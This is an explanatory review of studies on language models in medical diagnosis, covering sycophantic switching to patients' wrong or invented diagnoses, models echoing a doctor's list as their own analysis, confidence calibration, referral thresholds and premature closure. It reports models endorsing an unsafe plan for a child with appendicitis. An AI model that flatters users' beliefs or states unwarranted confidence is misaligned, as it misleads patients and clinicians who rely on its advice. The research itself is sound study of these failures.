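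*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 1,391 cases written in the first person, and each model listed five possible diagnoses for each case. A simulated patient then insisted on a belief for three turns without adding any symptoms. The belief could be a wrong diagnosis close to the right one, an unrelated disease, a problem in an unrelated organ or an invented disease such as "Avernex syndrome".

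On average, models moved the patient's wrong diagnosis to the top of the list in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when that diagnosis was close to the right one. For close diagnoses, the rate was 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 15.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the free versions of two popular assistants. When the patient suggested an invented disease, Sonnet never adopted it, Luna did in 2.8% of conversations, and Gemma-3-27B, an open model, did in half. Those switches can't be a proper weighing of evidence, because no patient can have a disease that doesn't exist. Models adopted the patient's belief most often, 43.0% of the time, when the patient said that their case was rare and that doctors had long dismissed them. Such claims give a model a reason to disregard prevalence.

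A patient's suggestion can change a model's diagnosis even when the model doesn't adopt it. When the patient insisted on a close diagnosis, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of conversations, usually to something the patient had not suggested. When the patient expressed mild doubt and named no disease, the models changed their leading diagnosis in an average of 65.0% of conversations. Some of this is instability, since Luna gave up 19.5% of the diagnoses it had rated most certain even when the patient only asked a neutral question. Both assistants lost about 12 points of accuracy on the exam cases when patients pressed a close diagnosis. The team had switched off the models' reasoning modes, so the results may not apply when those modes are on.

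### Dropping a correct diagnosis

A suggested wrong answer can displace a correct one even when nobody argues for it. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo and colleagues turned multiple-choice questions into conversations. A model first chose between the right answer and one wrong one. Each later turn introduced another wrong answer as an "alternative option" and asked the model whether to stick or switch. A single switch counted as a failure and ended the conversation, so a model that resists each suggestion 90% of the time would keep its answer through three of them only 73% of the time.

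They also removed the right answer and offered "none of the above", to test whether models could keep declining wrong diagnoses. In a shorter test, a model that had declined one wrong answer then saw either the right answer or another wrong one. The table gives results, in percent, for five of the seventeen models on MedQA exam questions.

| Model | Right with all options at once | Right answer kept to the end | "None of the above" kept to the end | Switched to a wrong answer | Switched to the right answer |
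|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5 | 89.8 | 69.5 | 4.2 | 93.1 |
| GPT-4o | 85.5 | 80.0 | 41.0 | 15.4 | 92.0 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 72.4 | 70.8 | 33.8 | 28.7 | 85.0 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 73.6 | 56.3 | 32.7 | 38.5 | 91.8 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 70.2 | 5.9 | 6.1 | 49.2 | 47.7 |

GPT-5.2 hardly ever gave up a right answer, but it gave up "none of the above" in three out of ten conversations. This is worrying for medical advice, because the right reply to a patient's successive guesses is often that none of them fits. Guo and colleagues report that models lost about twice as much accuracy when they had to keep "none of the above" as when they had to keep a right answer. That comparison is unreliable, because the baseline figures for "none of the above" in their tables are the same as the models' accuracy when the right answer was present.

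The paper also describes "blind switching", in which models accept right and wrong suggestions equally often. Qwen-3 32B did this, but the other four models in the table clearly distinguished between the two. (The paper's text gives GPT-5.2's rate of wrong switches on MedQA as about 20%, but its table lists that figure for a different set of cases.) Even Qwen-3's result may come from the format, since three Qwen-3 models of different sizes all kept the right answer about 6% of the time, as they would by tossing a coin at each of four turns.

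A model that gives up a correct early diagnosis for an unsupported later suggestion is making the opposite mistake to anchoring. It might suspect a heart problem, then drop the idea when the man mentions the furniture. Telling this model to keep its first diagnosis would help, but the same instruction would make an anchored model worse. It would also discourage the corrections that helped GPT-5-mini recover in the test by Fang and colleagues.

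### Doctors who get their own ideas back

Models give more weight to people who say they are doctors. Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, challenged correct answers from five open models with false medical claims. The models gave in to 9.0% of challenges from supposed physicians and 5.1% of those from laypeople. Some difference is reasonable, though a model can't check whether someone is a doctor. Invented references made the models more likely to accept a false claim in the opening question, but less likely to accept one after they had answered. In their written reasoning, the models examined the references more closely when the claim came after their answer.

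*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, in 21 configurations, on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model analysed a case alone, and then again with a doctor's list of diagnoses and next steps in the prompt. The models had instructions to work independently and not to mimic the doctor.

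The models repeated the doctor's ideas and presented them as their own analysis. The share of replies with at least three of the doctor's diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5%, and the share with at least three of her next steps rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. Without open agreement to show that the model is following her, a doctor may mistake her own idea for a second opinion and count the same evidence twice.

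When the doctor's list contained the right diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 percentage points more often than when they worked alone. Copying the list would also produce a gain, so this figure is weak evidence of better reasoning. When the researchers removed the right diagnosis from the list and replaced the next steps with poor ones, the models included the right diagnosis 5.4 points less often on average, and GPT-4o 29.8 points less often. Across twenty runs of each case, GPT-4o repeated at least once 78% of the steps that reviewers judged potentially fatal, while Gemini 3 Pro, at its high reasoning setting, repeated 11%.

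### What the countermeasures achieved

Warnings in the prompt help a little. Schmidgall and colleagues found that a short warning about the bias in question raised average accuracy on the altered questions by 3.5 to 6.5 points in five of six models. Zuo and colleagues found that telling a model to look for bias in the patient's account changed accuracy by −2.5 to +7.8 points. Telling it to consider all relevant medical aspects worked more consistently, raising accuracy by 2.5 to 5.5 points in all six models.

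Zuo's team also had a second model, o1-mini, diagnose the patient from the finished conversation. Accuracy with biased patients rose by 10 to 39 points for five models and fell by 1 point for GPT-4o. The team attributes the gains to separating the conversation from the diagnosis, but o1-mini was also better at diagnosis than most of the models it replaced. It got 85.1% right when it interviewed the biased patients itself, compared with at most 75.5% when it read another model's conversation. To isolate the effect of separation, the researchers would have to give the transcript to a fresh copy of the model that held the conversation.

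Making a model harder to sway can also make it harder to correct. When Shapira, Cheng and Orgad used prompts that warned only against deferring to the user, the models became less responsive to both users and reliable sources. The two reductions were closely correlated (0.87, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Lopez and colleagues found the same trade-off when a doctor argued with GPT-5 about its diagnosis. With more reasoning, GPT-5 kept a correct diagnosis against a plausible wrong argument 93.8% of the time, up from 54.3%. But it accepted a correct argument against a wrong diagnosis only 26.3% of the time, down from 86.4%.

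Lopez and colleagues recommend asking the model for its own list before the doctor shares hers, though they did not test this workflow. The first list would be free of her influence, but later ones might not be. In the test by Manoranjan and colleagues, every model gave its diagnoses before the patient named a disease, and many still switched. A doctor who works this way should therefore keep the first list.

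Lopez and colleagues tested a filter that runs a case twenty times and keeps only the next steps that appear in more than half of the replies. On average, 32.1% of the potentially fatal steps appeared in at least one reply, but only 5.3% passed the filter, and about three quarters of the helpful steps were kept. The benefit over a single reply is smaller than the drop from 32.1% to 5.3%, because a step that appears once in twenty runs would usually be absent from a single reply too.

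Their most promising remedy was to state the doctor's uncertainty. They added a sentence in which she said that she was not confident in her reasoning, that she was inexperienced, or both. Without these additions, the flawed list reduced the share of GPT-5's replies that included the right diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%. Each of the three versions closed that gap, and the models still benefited from good lists. This suggests the trade-off is avoidable when the prompt indicates how far to trust the source. The additions did not reliably stop the most dangerous errors. GPT-5 still repeated between 37.0% and 51.9% of the potentially fatal steps at least once in twenty runs, compared with 40.7% without them.

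## Whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy

GPT-5 handled a doctor's flawed list better when the doctor said how unsure she was. A model could help patients in the same way by saying how unsure it is. If the man with chest pain reads that he has "an 80% chance" of a pulled muscle, that figure helps him only if the model's diagnoses are right about 80% of the time when it gives them an 80% chance. It also helps if the model gives lower probabilities to its wrong diagnoses than to its correct ones.

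### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. Discrimination is the tendency to be more confident in right answers than in wrong ones.

| Model | Stated confidence | Diagnoses | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10 | 6 |
| B | 90% | 5 | 4 |
| B | 60% | 5 | 2 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the four patients it misdiagnosed. Model B is overconfident at both confidence levels, but a doctor who rechecked only the diagnoses it made with 60% confidence would find three of its four errors.

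The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bands of similar confidence, often ten of equal width, and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = sum over bands of (answers in band / all answers) × |accuracy in band − mean confidence in band|

Model A has one band with no gap, so its ECE is 0. Model B's ECE is 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.4 − 0.6| = 0.15, an average gap of 15 percentage points.

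The Brier score is the average squared distance between the confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/n) × sum of (confidence − outcome)²

For Model A, the six right answers contribute 0.16 each and the four wrong ones 0.36 each, so the average is 0.24. For Model B, the sum is 4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 + 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36 = 2.25, so the average is 0.225. Lower is better on both measures, so Model A does better on ECE and Model B does better on the Brier score.

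They differ because the Brier score also rewards discrimination, which is how well a model separates likely from unlikely diagnoses. The score equals a miscalibration term (0.025 for Model B), minus a discrimination term (0.04), plus a term that depends only on overall accuracy (0.24 for both models). *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) describes this split as standard in medical forecasting and warns against using a measure of discrimination in place of one of calibration. Discrimination is commonly measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Model B scores 0.71 and Model A scores 0.5, the same as guessing. Halving all of Model B's confidence figures would change its calibration but leave its AUROC at 0.71.

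ECE also needs many cases. If a confidence band contains only one answer, given at 70% confidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 30 points if the answer is right and 70 if it is wrong. Even a perfectly calibrated model therefore shows some error in a small study.

### Where the number comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence rating from a model is to ask for one. This works with any chatbot, but the rating can depend on how the question is worded. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, asked models to rate their answers from 0 ("definitely uncertain") to 100 ("definitely certain") and treated a rating of 70 as a 70% probability, though the ratings may not have been probabilities.

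Researchers can instead read token probabilities, which Gao and colleagues tried with little success on yes-or-no questions. A lettered option takes one token, but the name of a disease usually takes several, so *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) adds up the logarithms of each candidate's token probabilities and rescales the results so that the candidates' probabilities total 100%. Longer names tend to get lower probabilities, because each extra token multiplies the probability by another number below one. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* argues that models' token probabilities are often well calibrated after their first training on text, but lose that calibration when developers train the models to give answers that people like.

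A model's stated confidence can differ greatly from its token probabilities. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tested models on exam questions from which they had removed the right answer. A small Llama-3 model stated an average confidence of 97%, while its token probabilities averaged 28%. GPT-4o's figures were 86% and 88%. The researchers take this agreement as a sign of better calibration, but GPT-4o chose the acceptable option only 38% of the time, so both figures were far too high.

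A third method is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. If 14 of 20 replies name muscle strain, the confidence is 70%. This takes twenty times as much computation as asking once, and someone has to decide which wordings mean the same disease. In *Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering*, Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models and found that disagreement reveals arbitrary errors but misses those that a model repeats every time. This method would not have flagged GPT-4's estimates after the positive urine culture, which were wrong but nearly the same in all hundred runs.

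In autumn 2026, several companies released "decision models", which return a probability for each of a fixed set of answers and write no text. Jev, from TypeSafe AI, was the first to become popular.

### Symptoms and case descriptions

*Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the evidence closest to a patient's chat with a model. It tested five models by giving them patient information in stages. At each stage, the model divided its probability among four actions: ask for more information, recommend self-care, recommend a non-urgent appointment, or recommend urgent care. Researchers had labelled one action as correct. The main test had 135 such decisions from 62 cases.

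Expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.133 for DeepSeek Flash to 0.317 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT Sol, which chose actions best overall, scored 0.241. For comparison, a rule that used no information about the patient, and set its confidence in each action to how often that action had been correct in other cases, scored 0.009.

Like Model A, that rule uses only the base rates, which is both its strength and its weakness. The Brier score, summed over the four actions, gives a fairer ranking, and lower is better. The rule scored 0.730, while Jev scored 0.610, DeepSeek Flash 0.630, GPT Sol 0.632 and GPT Luna 0.667. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than the rule, at 0.793. So four of the five models used the patients' descriptions to improve on the base rates, although their probabilities were often off by 15 or 20 points. The models ran with reasoning off or at a minimum, and more reasoning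 might have improved these scores. The study also tested the choice of action rather than diagnosis.

*Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 172 exam questions and 70 case descriptions. Most of the cases were published reports of rare joint and immune diseases or conditions that resemble them. Each case came with a list of 5 to 18 candidate diagnoses, which included the right one in 52 cases. The table shows accuracy and average confidence, in percent, for the exam questions in English and those 52 cases.

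| Model | Exam: accuracy | Exam: confidence | Cases: accuracy | Cases: confidence | Cases: right when at least 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 99.4 | 98.8 | 76.9 | 81.4 | 23 of 23 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97.7 | 91.4 | 63.5 | 70.3 | 21 of 22 |
| Clef | 93.0 | 91.3 | 59.6 | 62.4 | 5 of 5 |
| Jev | 91.9 | 91.9 | 50.0 | 65.9 | 11 of 13 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 86.0 | 93.4 | 40.4 | 73.0 | 11 of 15 |

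All five models were less confident about the cases than about the exam, but their confidence fell by less than their accuracy. Jev's confidence matched its accuracy on the exam but was 16 points too high on the cases. The confidence of GPT-6 Sol, a strong general model that simply wrote down its probabilities, was only 4 or 5 points too high. It made no errors in the 23 answers where it was at least 90% confident, but with so few answers, its true accuracy at that level could still be as low as 86%. All the models chose from a list of candidate answers, which a patient's message doesn't provide.

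Symptom-checker apps have shown probabilities to patients for years. *Does an App a Day Keep the Doctor Away?* reports that Ada, one of the best-known apps, shows users what proportion of people with their symptoms have each condition. In *Comparison of Two Symptom Checkers (Ada and Symptoma) in the Emergency Department*, Ada's first suggestion matched the patient's diagnosis 14% of the time, and was either a match or plausible 58% of the time. Symptoma's figures were 4% and 38%. These figures measure accuracy. To test calibration, researchers would have to take all the users who were shown "6 in 10" for a disease and count how many had it. The result would depend heavily on what counted as a right answer. An app with Ada's accuracy and an average confidence of 58% would look well calibrated if plausible diagnoses counted, but 44 points overconfident if only exact matches did.

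### Exam questions and scans

Calibration is much easier to study with exam questions, and the best general models are well calibrated on them. Boie and colleagues asked six models 2,000 questions from Indian medical exams. The average expected calibration error (lower is better) was 0.060 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.063 for GPT-5 and 0.127 for GPT-4o. More accurate models weren't always better calibrated, as Gemini 2.5 came second in accuracy but fifth in calibration. On 500 questions from the same collection, Tahermazandarani and colleagues found that GPT-5 was right 82.8% of the time with an average confidence of 80.9%, while GPT-4o was right 78.4% of the time with an average confidence of 90.9%.

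The paper also tested the models on questions with added warnings, such as a note that some clinical details might be incomplete. The models' confidence barely changed, which the paper counts as a failure to recognise uncertainty. But the questions still contained all the original facts and accuracy barely changed either, so a calibrated model's confidence should have stayed the same.

*Self-Reported Confidence of Large Language Models in Gastroenterology* (2025) reports that older models' confidence stayed about the same as questions got harder and accuracy fell. Overconfidence remains common outside medicine too. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average across a range of tasks.

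High stated confidence is also more reliable in some models than in others. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), 1.7% of the answers Jev gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, compared with 12.8% for Solar Decide Flash. If a hospital accepted every answer at that level of confidence, its error rate would be about seven times as high with Solar Decide Flash as with Jev.

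Good calibration on exams carries over poorly to advice for patients. A model that gets 97% of questions right can give 95% confidence for every answer and have an expected calibration error of only 0.02, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Harder cases expose this weakness, as Jev's results in rheumatology showed. Calibration figures from exams are therefore best read as the most favourable case.

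Models that interpret medical images do worse. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on questions about scans and found them all overconfident. Qwen3-VL-32B, for example, was right 65% of the time with an average confidence of 95%. Larger models were no better calibrated than smaller ones, whereas Boie and colleagues found that the full GPT-5 was better calibrated than its two smaller versions. The size of these gaps is weak evidence about text chats with a leading model, because the tested models are much smaller and some of their errors come from misreading the image. The gap was wider when the models wrote their own answers than when they chose from a few options, which is more relevant because models also write their own answers in a chat.

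### The rest of the differential

Most of these studies check only the answer that a model ranks first. Suppose that for each of a hundred patients like the man with chest pain, a model gives probabilities of 60% for muscle strain, 38% for acid reflux and 2% for acute coronary syndrome. If sixty of them have a strain, the first answer is perfectly calibrated and its ECE is zero. The ECE would still be zero if 25 of the hundred had acute coronary syndrome, and a doctor who relied on the 2% would send those 25 patients home.

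Averages across many diseases hide errors too. If 2% of a model's diagnoses are pulmonary embolism, and it is 90% confident in them but right only 40% of the time, those diagnoses add at most 0.01 to its ECE. Boie and colleagues found large differences between specialties, with an average ECE of 0.041 for skin diseases and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where models were overconfident. (They add that an ECE of 0.10 means at least one decision in ten is confidently wrong. It doesn't: a model that is always right and always 90% confident also has an ECE of 0.10.)

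A useful test would therefore check the probability of each important disease separately, and *DDx-TRACE* (2026) collects the data to do so. In its 211 cases from brain and nerve imaging, a model requests scans one at a time and gives four diagnoses with probabilities after each scan. But the benchmark's confidence score adds up the probability on acceptable diagnoses and subtracts the probability on the rest, which rewards overconfidence. If a model's first choice has a 60% chance of being acceptable and its other choices have a lower chance, it gets the best average score by putting 100% on the first. The Brier score avoids this problem because a model gets its best expected score by stating the true probability.

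Ranking a differential by token probabilities has had limited success. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* (Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues, 2026) tested this on lists that GPT-4 and two other old models had written for 392 published cases. A small separate model scored how predictable each diagnosis was from the case description. The right diagnosis scored better than the average wrong one in about nine lists out of ten, but it did not reliably score better than the best-scoring wrong one, which is the comparison a doctor needs. The AUROC over all the diagnoses was 0.666.

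### How far a new fact should move a judgement

A model can be well calibrated on average and still give some findings too much weight and others too little. Script concordance tests, which medical schools have used for decades, test this directly. PC Med Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* explains that test-takers read a case, learn a new fact, and judge how it changes the likelihood of a diagnosis or the value of a treatment. For example, they might judge how the chance of muscle strain changes if pressing on the man's chest doesn't hurt. Experts often disagree about such questions, so answers usually earn more credit when more members of an expert panel chose them.

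McCoy and colleagues published a test of this kind for language models in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Their preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, describes 750 questions from ten collections. According to The Gateway, the best of ten models scored 67.8%, and the models overall did about as well as first- or second-year medical students and worse than senior residents. The models also treated irrelevant details as important roughly 90% of the time.

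This is the opposite of anchoring, but it could still cause premature closure if a model treated a trivial detail as confirmation of its first idea. The comparison with doctors needs some caution because the panel's opinion can differ from the evidence. If the panel overrated a positive stress test, as the primary care practitioners did, a model that used the correct likelihood ratio would lose marks.

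### Wrong confidence and the wrong decision to answer

*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, from November 2026, has separate names for wrong confidence in a diagnosis and wrong judgement about whether to answer. Semantic miscalibration means that confidence in a claim doesn't match how often such claims are right. Metacognitive miscalibration means that a model misjudges its own competence, and so misjudges whether to answer, ask or hand over to someone else. (The framework has two further categories, for models that fail to follow a probability they were given and for models whose answers lack variety.)

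The paper proposes testing models on pairs of medical cases, one complete and one missing necessary facts. Researchers would record the model's confidence and whether it answers, asks for more information or abstains. A model needs better calibration if its confidence is wrong, or a better policy for when to answer if its confidence is sound but it still answers the incomplete case.

Tahermazandarani and colleagues came close to this test when they replaced the right answer to each exam question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5's average confidence fell from 81% to 69%, so its confidence partly reflected the problem, but it chose the new option only 19% of the time. GPT-4o chose it 38% of the time, yet it gave a wrong answer with at least 80% confidence on 43% of the questions, compared with 19% for GPT-5. GPT-5's confidence was therefore more appropriate,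 although GPT-4o was better at deciding when to abstain. The test is a little unfair to both models, because the questions still contained enough information to determine the right answer, and the models had no option to indicate that this answer was missing from the list.

Madrid-García and colleagues offered "None of the above" as an answer. In the 18 rheumatology cases where every listed diagnosis was wrong, GPT-6 Sol never chose it and GPT-6 Luna chose it four times. Without that option, six of the nine model set-ups gave at least one wrong diagnosis a probability of 90% or more.

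Griot and colleagues (*Nature Communications*, 2025) found this kind of failure on MetaMedQA, a set of 1,373 exam questions. They argued from it that language models lack the metacognition, or awareness of their own knowledge, that reliable medical reasoning requires. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) objects that metacognition is not one ability. A model that can tell its right answers from its wrong ones may still fail to notice that the right answer is missing, that a question has no knowable answer, or that it should abstain. GPT-5's behaviour supports the objection, since its confidence was well calibrated on ordinary questions but it rarely abstained when it should have.

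Whether a model decides to answer also depends on how it is asked. In the triage study by You and colleagues, Jev chose to ask for more information at only 3 of the 37 points labelled as needing it. When the team asked separately whether the information was sufficient, Jev flagged 36 of those 37 points as insufficient, but it also flagged 54 of the 98 points where the information was sufficient. By the Brier score, its probabilities on the separate question were no better than stating the base rate of 27% every time.

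Developers seldom publish figures that would help users judge whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The November 2026 paper surveyed reports on about two dozen model releases after GPT-4, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6, and found no calibration measures.

### Correcting confidence after training

If a model is consistently overconfident, a simple formula can correct its stated confidence. A doctor who knew Model B's record could read its 90% as 80% and its 60% as 40%. The ECE would then fall from 0.15 to 0, and the Brier score from 0.225 to 0.20. Platt scaling makes this kind of correction with a smooth S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression with a series of steps. Both methods fit the correction to cases with known answers and leave the model unchanged.

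Byun and colleagues found that these corrections worked far better than changing the prompt. When mid-sized models stated their confidence in their own written answers, Platt scaling cut the ECE from 0.419 to 0.042, and isotonic regression cut it to 0.035. The improvement looks smaller when the error is measured with bands that each hold the same number of answers, because about 0.10 then remained.

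Neither method can make a model better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because both keep the answers in essentially the same order of confidence. Model B's AUROC is still 0.71 after the correction, and the wrong diagnosis in its top group still ranks above the two right ones in its lower group. Byun and colleagues changed the order by adding a score for whether the answer was based on the image. AUROC rose by an average of 5.3 points, and by 7.3 points on questions without answer options. A version for text might remove the patient's key findings and check whether the model still names the same disease.

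*Just how sure are you?* (Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues, 2026) retrained two small image models to state better confidence. It ran each question ten times, with the image and with a black square instead, and trained the model to state a confidence close to its measured accuracy. On the set of questions used for training MedGemma-4B, the retrained model's ECE was 0.184, much worse than the 0.050 of a method that combines answers to several prompts. But that method's ECE was low largely because its confidence stayed near its average accuracy, as Model A's does. Its AUROC was 0.693, compared with 0.926 for the retrained model. The retrained model also had a better Brier score (0.111 against 0.196), partly because its accuracy rose by ten points. On the hardest set of questions, where accuracy was between 18% and 24%, no method could separate right answers from wrong ones.

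A model's confidence needs to match its accuracy at every stage of a consultation, including before it has most of the facts. *DDO* (2025) trains a model's confidence on consultation records cut off at different points, with the final diagnosis as the target. Other approaches reward calibrated answers during training or use conformal prediction, which gives a set of diagnoses meant to contain the right one at a chosen rate.

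Any correction learned from past cases also assumes that new patients resemble the old ones. You et al. chose a cut-off at which Jev would ask for unnecessary information in at most 10% of the cases used to set the cut-off. On new cases from the same benchmark, the rate was 15% or 16%, depending on how they obtained the probability. A correction could be even less accurate if it were moved between hospitals with very different disease prevalences, such as those in Lund and Dar es Salaam.

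## When a model should ask, abstain or refer

A model needs more than well-calibrated probabilities to decide what to advise. Suppose it correctly gives the man at home a 60% chance of acid reflux and an 8% chance of an acute coronary syndrome. It could suggest an antacid, ask another question or send him to an emergency department. The best choice depends on how bad each possible mistake would be for him.

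### The threshold for referral

In 1975 the American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a rule for deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. The same rule works for referral. Let p be the probability of the dangerous disease and B the benefit of referring someone who has it. Let C be the cost of referring someone who doesn't, such as a lost night, a bill and some unnecessary tests. Referral gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so it is worthwhile on average when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C. Rearranged, this becomes

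refer if p > C / (C + B)

If B is 20 times C, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. The man's 8% is above it, so he should go to the emergency department even though he most likely has reflux. A model can tell him both things. If it bases the referral only on the most likely diagnosis, it will tell people like him to stay home even when all its probabilities are right.

B and C are hard to choose because they depend on the patient's circumstances, which a chatbot is seldom told. If the man lives three hours from a hospital and would have to pay for the journey, B might be only five times C. The threshold would then be 17%, and an 8% probability would no longer justify the trip, though it might justify calling a doctor the same day, which takes less time and money.

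Abstaining can also harm patients. If a chatbot tells a man with chest pain only that it cannot diagnose him, and he stays at home, the result is the same as if it had told him to stay there.

### What another question is worth

Suppose the man's first message puts his chance of an acute coronary syndrome at 3%. That is below the threshold for referral, so without more information the model should not refer him. Of 1,000 people like him, 30 have the syndrome and lose the benefit of referral. Each missed case counts as 20 needless referrals, so the total loss is equivalent to 30 × 20 = 600 needless referrals.

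The model could first ask whether the pain spreads to his arm or jaw. Suppose 60% of people with the syndrome would say yes, and 10% of people without it. A yes has a likelihood ratio of 6 and raises his probability of having the syndrome to about 16%, so the model refers him. A no lowers it to 1.4%, so he stays at home. Among the 1,000 people, the model now refers 18 of the 30 who have the syndrome and 97 of the 970 who don't. The 12 missed cases count for 20 units each and the 97 needless referrals for 1 each, so the total loss falls from 600 to 337. On average, each question takes seconds to answer and reduces the loss by about a quarter of a needless referral.

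The answer to the same question would not change the advice if his probability were already 30%, because a no would still leave it at 16%, above the threshold. It would not change the advice at 0.5% either, because a yes would raise the probability to only 3%. With these numbers, the answer can change the advice only if the starting probability is between about 0.8% and 10%. Pauker and Kassirer described a similar pair of limits for medical tests in 1980, and some diagnostic programs use a related calculation to choose their questions.

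A patient whose first message describes a typical heart attack needs an ambulance, and further questions would only delay it. When there is time, people seem willing to answer questions. *Towards Better Health Conversations* reports four Google studies with 163 participants, who valued a model's questions even when these delayed its answer by several turns.

### Answers that should have been withheld

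Handler and colleagues tested how often GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and DeepSeek R1 answer when they should ask, abstain or refer. They removed the correct option from half of a set of 500 MedQA exam questions and let the models choose an option or abstain. Gemini chose a wrong option on 55% of the altered questions and Claude on 81%, with the other models in between. The range was almost the same, 53% to 82%, on questions from African medical schools.

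The team then used HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 health conversations, for which 262 doctors wrote scoring criteria. The team selected 861 questions of four kinds and defined premature closure differently for each. The table gives the average rate for each kind across the five models. The 30% for uncertain questions is calculated from the other figures.

| Kind of question | Number | Counted as premature closure if the model | Average rate |
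|---|---|---|---|
| Vague, low risk | 181 | answered without asking for more information | 81% |
| Vague, possibly urgent | 180 | gave advice without suitable urgency | 19% |
| Uncertain | 250 | answered confidently, without hedging or asking | about 30% |
| Enough information | 250 | (a direct answer never counted) | 0% |

Overall, the models gave unsuitable responses 30% of the time. Individual models' rates of unsuitable responses ranged from 73% to 96% on the vague low-risk questions and from 5% to 36% on the vague urgent ones. Handler and colleagues conclude that models respond to signs of danger but often fail to detect missing information when a case looks harmless.

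The worst results came from HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 cases written by doctors. In 191 of them, the doctors tried to provoke an unsafe answer, and the models gave one 78% of the time. In one case, the user described a five-year-old with clear signs of appendicitis and asked for notes sending the child home with antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 endorsed the plan, but Gemini 2.5 Pro refused. The tendency extends beyond medicine. Handler and colleagues cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 test by Kirichenko and colleagues, as evidence that even strong models often fail to recognise when they should not answer.

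A safety prompt reduced all these rates. For the exam questions, it was an instruction to abstain unless highly confident that one option was correct. The average rate of wrong choices on the altered questions fell from about 70% to 48%. Grok 3 improved most, from 75% to 29% on MedQA, but it also lost accuracy on the questions that still had a correct option. The other four models lost only 1.0 percentage point on average.

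For the conversations, the prompt told models to recommend immediate care if a situation might be urgent, and to express uncertainty if they lacked information. Premature closure fell from 30% to 23% on HealthBench and from 78% to 65% on the provocative cases. On the vague urgent questions, Grok 3's rate fell from 19.6% to 6.1%. The prompt is a weak precaution, but it didn't make the models more hesitant when they had enough information. They asked or referred in 3.5% of those cases with or without it.

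### What the rates measure

The altered exam questions left out an answer option but kept all the facts about the patient, as in the similar test by Tahermazandarani and colleagues. A model may have recognised the disease, failed to find it on the list and picked the closest option. Researchers could test whether models notice missing facts by keeping the options and deleting the finding needed to choose between them.

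The vague low-risk questions are more like a chat, but the definition of premature closure is very broad. In one example, a patient mentioned recurrent hand tremors with no context, and Grok 3 listed possible causes in detail, gave some interim advice and recommended follow-up care. Handler and colleagues present this as premature closure because the model didn't ask for more information. Doctors had judged that these questions needed more context, so Grok 3 should probably have asked. But listing several causes and recommending a doctor is nearly the opposite of settling on one diagnosis.

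This matters for the headline figure because the vague low-risk questions produced about 147 of the roughly 257 unsuitable answers per model. The prompts may also have raised the count. The standard prompt asked for "a clear, direct, and clinically appropriate response", which discourages questions. The safety prompt asked for uncertainty but didn't mention asking questions, even though only a request for more information could satisfy the definition.

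The lower figure for urgent questions is the more serious one under the threshold rule, because failing to send an urgent case to hospital can be fatal. When a disease is unlikely to be dangerous, a direct answer carries little risk, and an extra question may not change the advice. Newer models may have improved. In 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-4o made errors in 20.6% of urgent HealthBench conversations and that GPT-5 in its thinking mode made them in 0.4%. Those figures use different criteria, so they aren't directly comparable with the 5% to 36%.

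GPT-5.4 assigned the labels and Claude Opus 4.7 checked them, although both were also among the models tested. Their agreement was fairly good (0.685 out of 1). GPT-5.4's labels did not obviously favour it, since they gave it the lowest rate on HealthBench but gave Claude the lowest on the provocative cases. Still, two models can agree with each other and differ from doctors. Language models can also be poor judges. In *IatroBench* (2026), a test of the harm done by withholding medical advice, the main language-model judge found no such harm in 86.6% of the cases where a more structured evaluation did.

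### Missed emergencies and needless referrals

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. A single accuracy figure summarizes triage performance poorly because it depends on the mix of cases. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports 89% accuracy for six models, but half of its cases were emergencies, so a program that sent everyone to hospital would have scored 50%.

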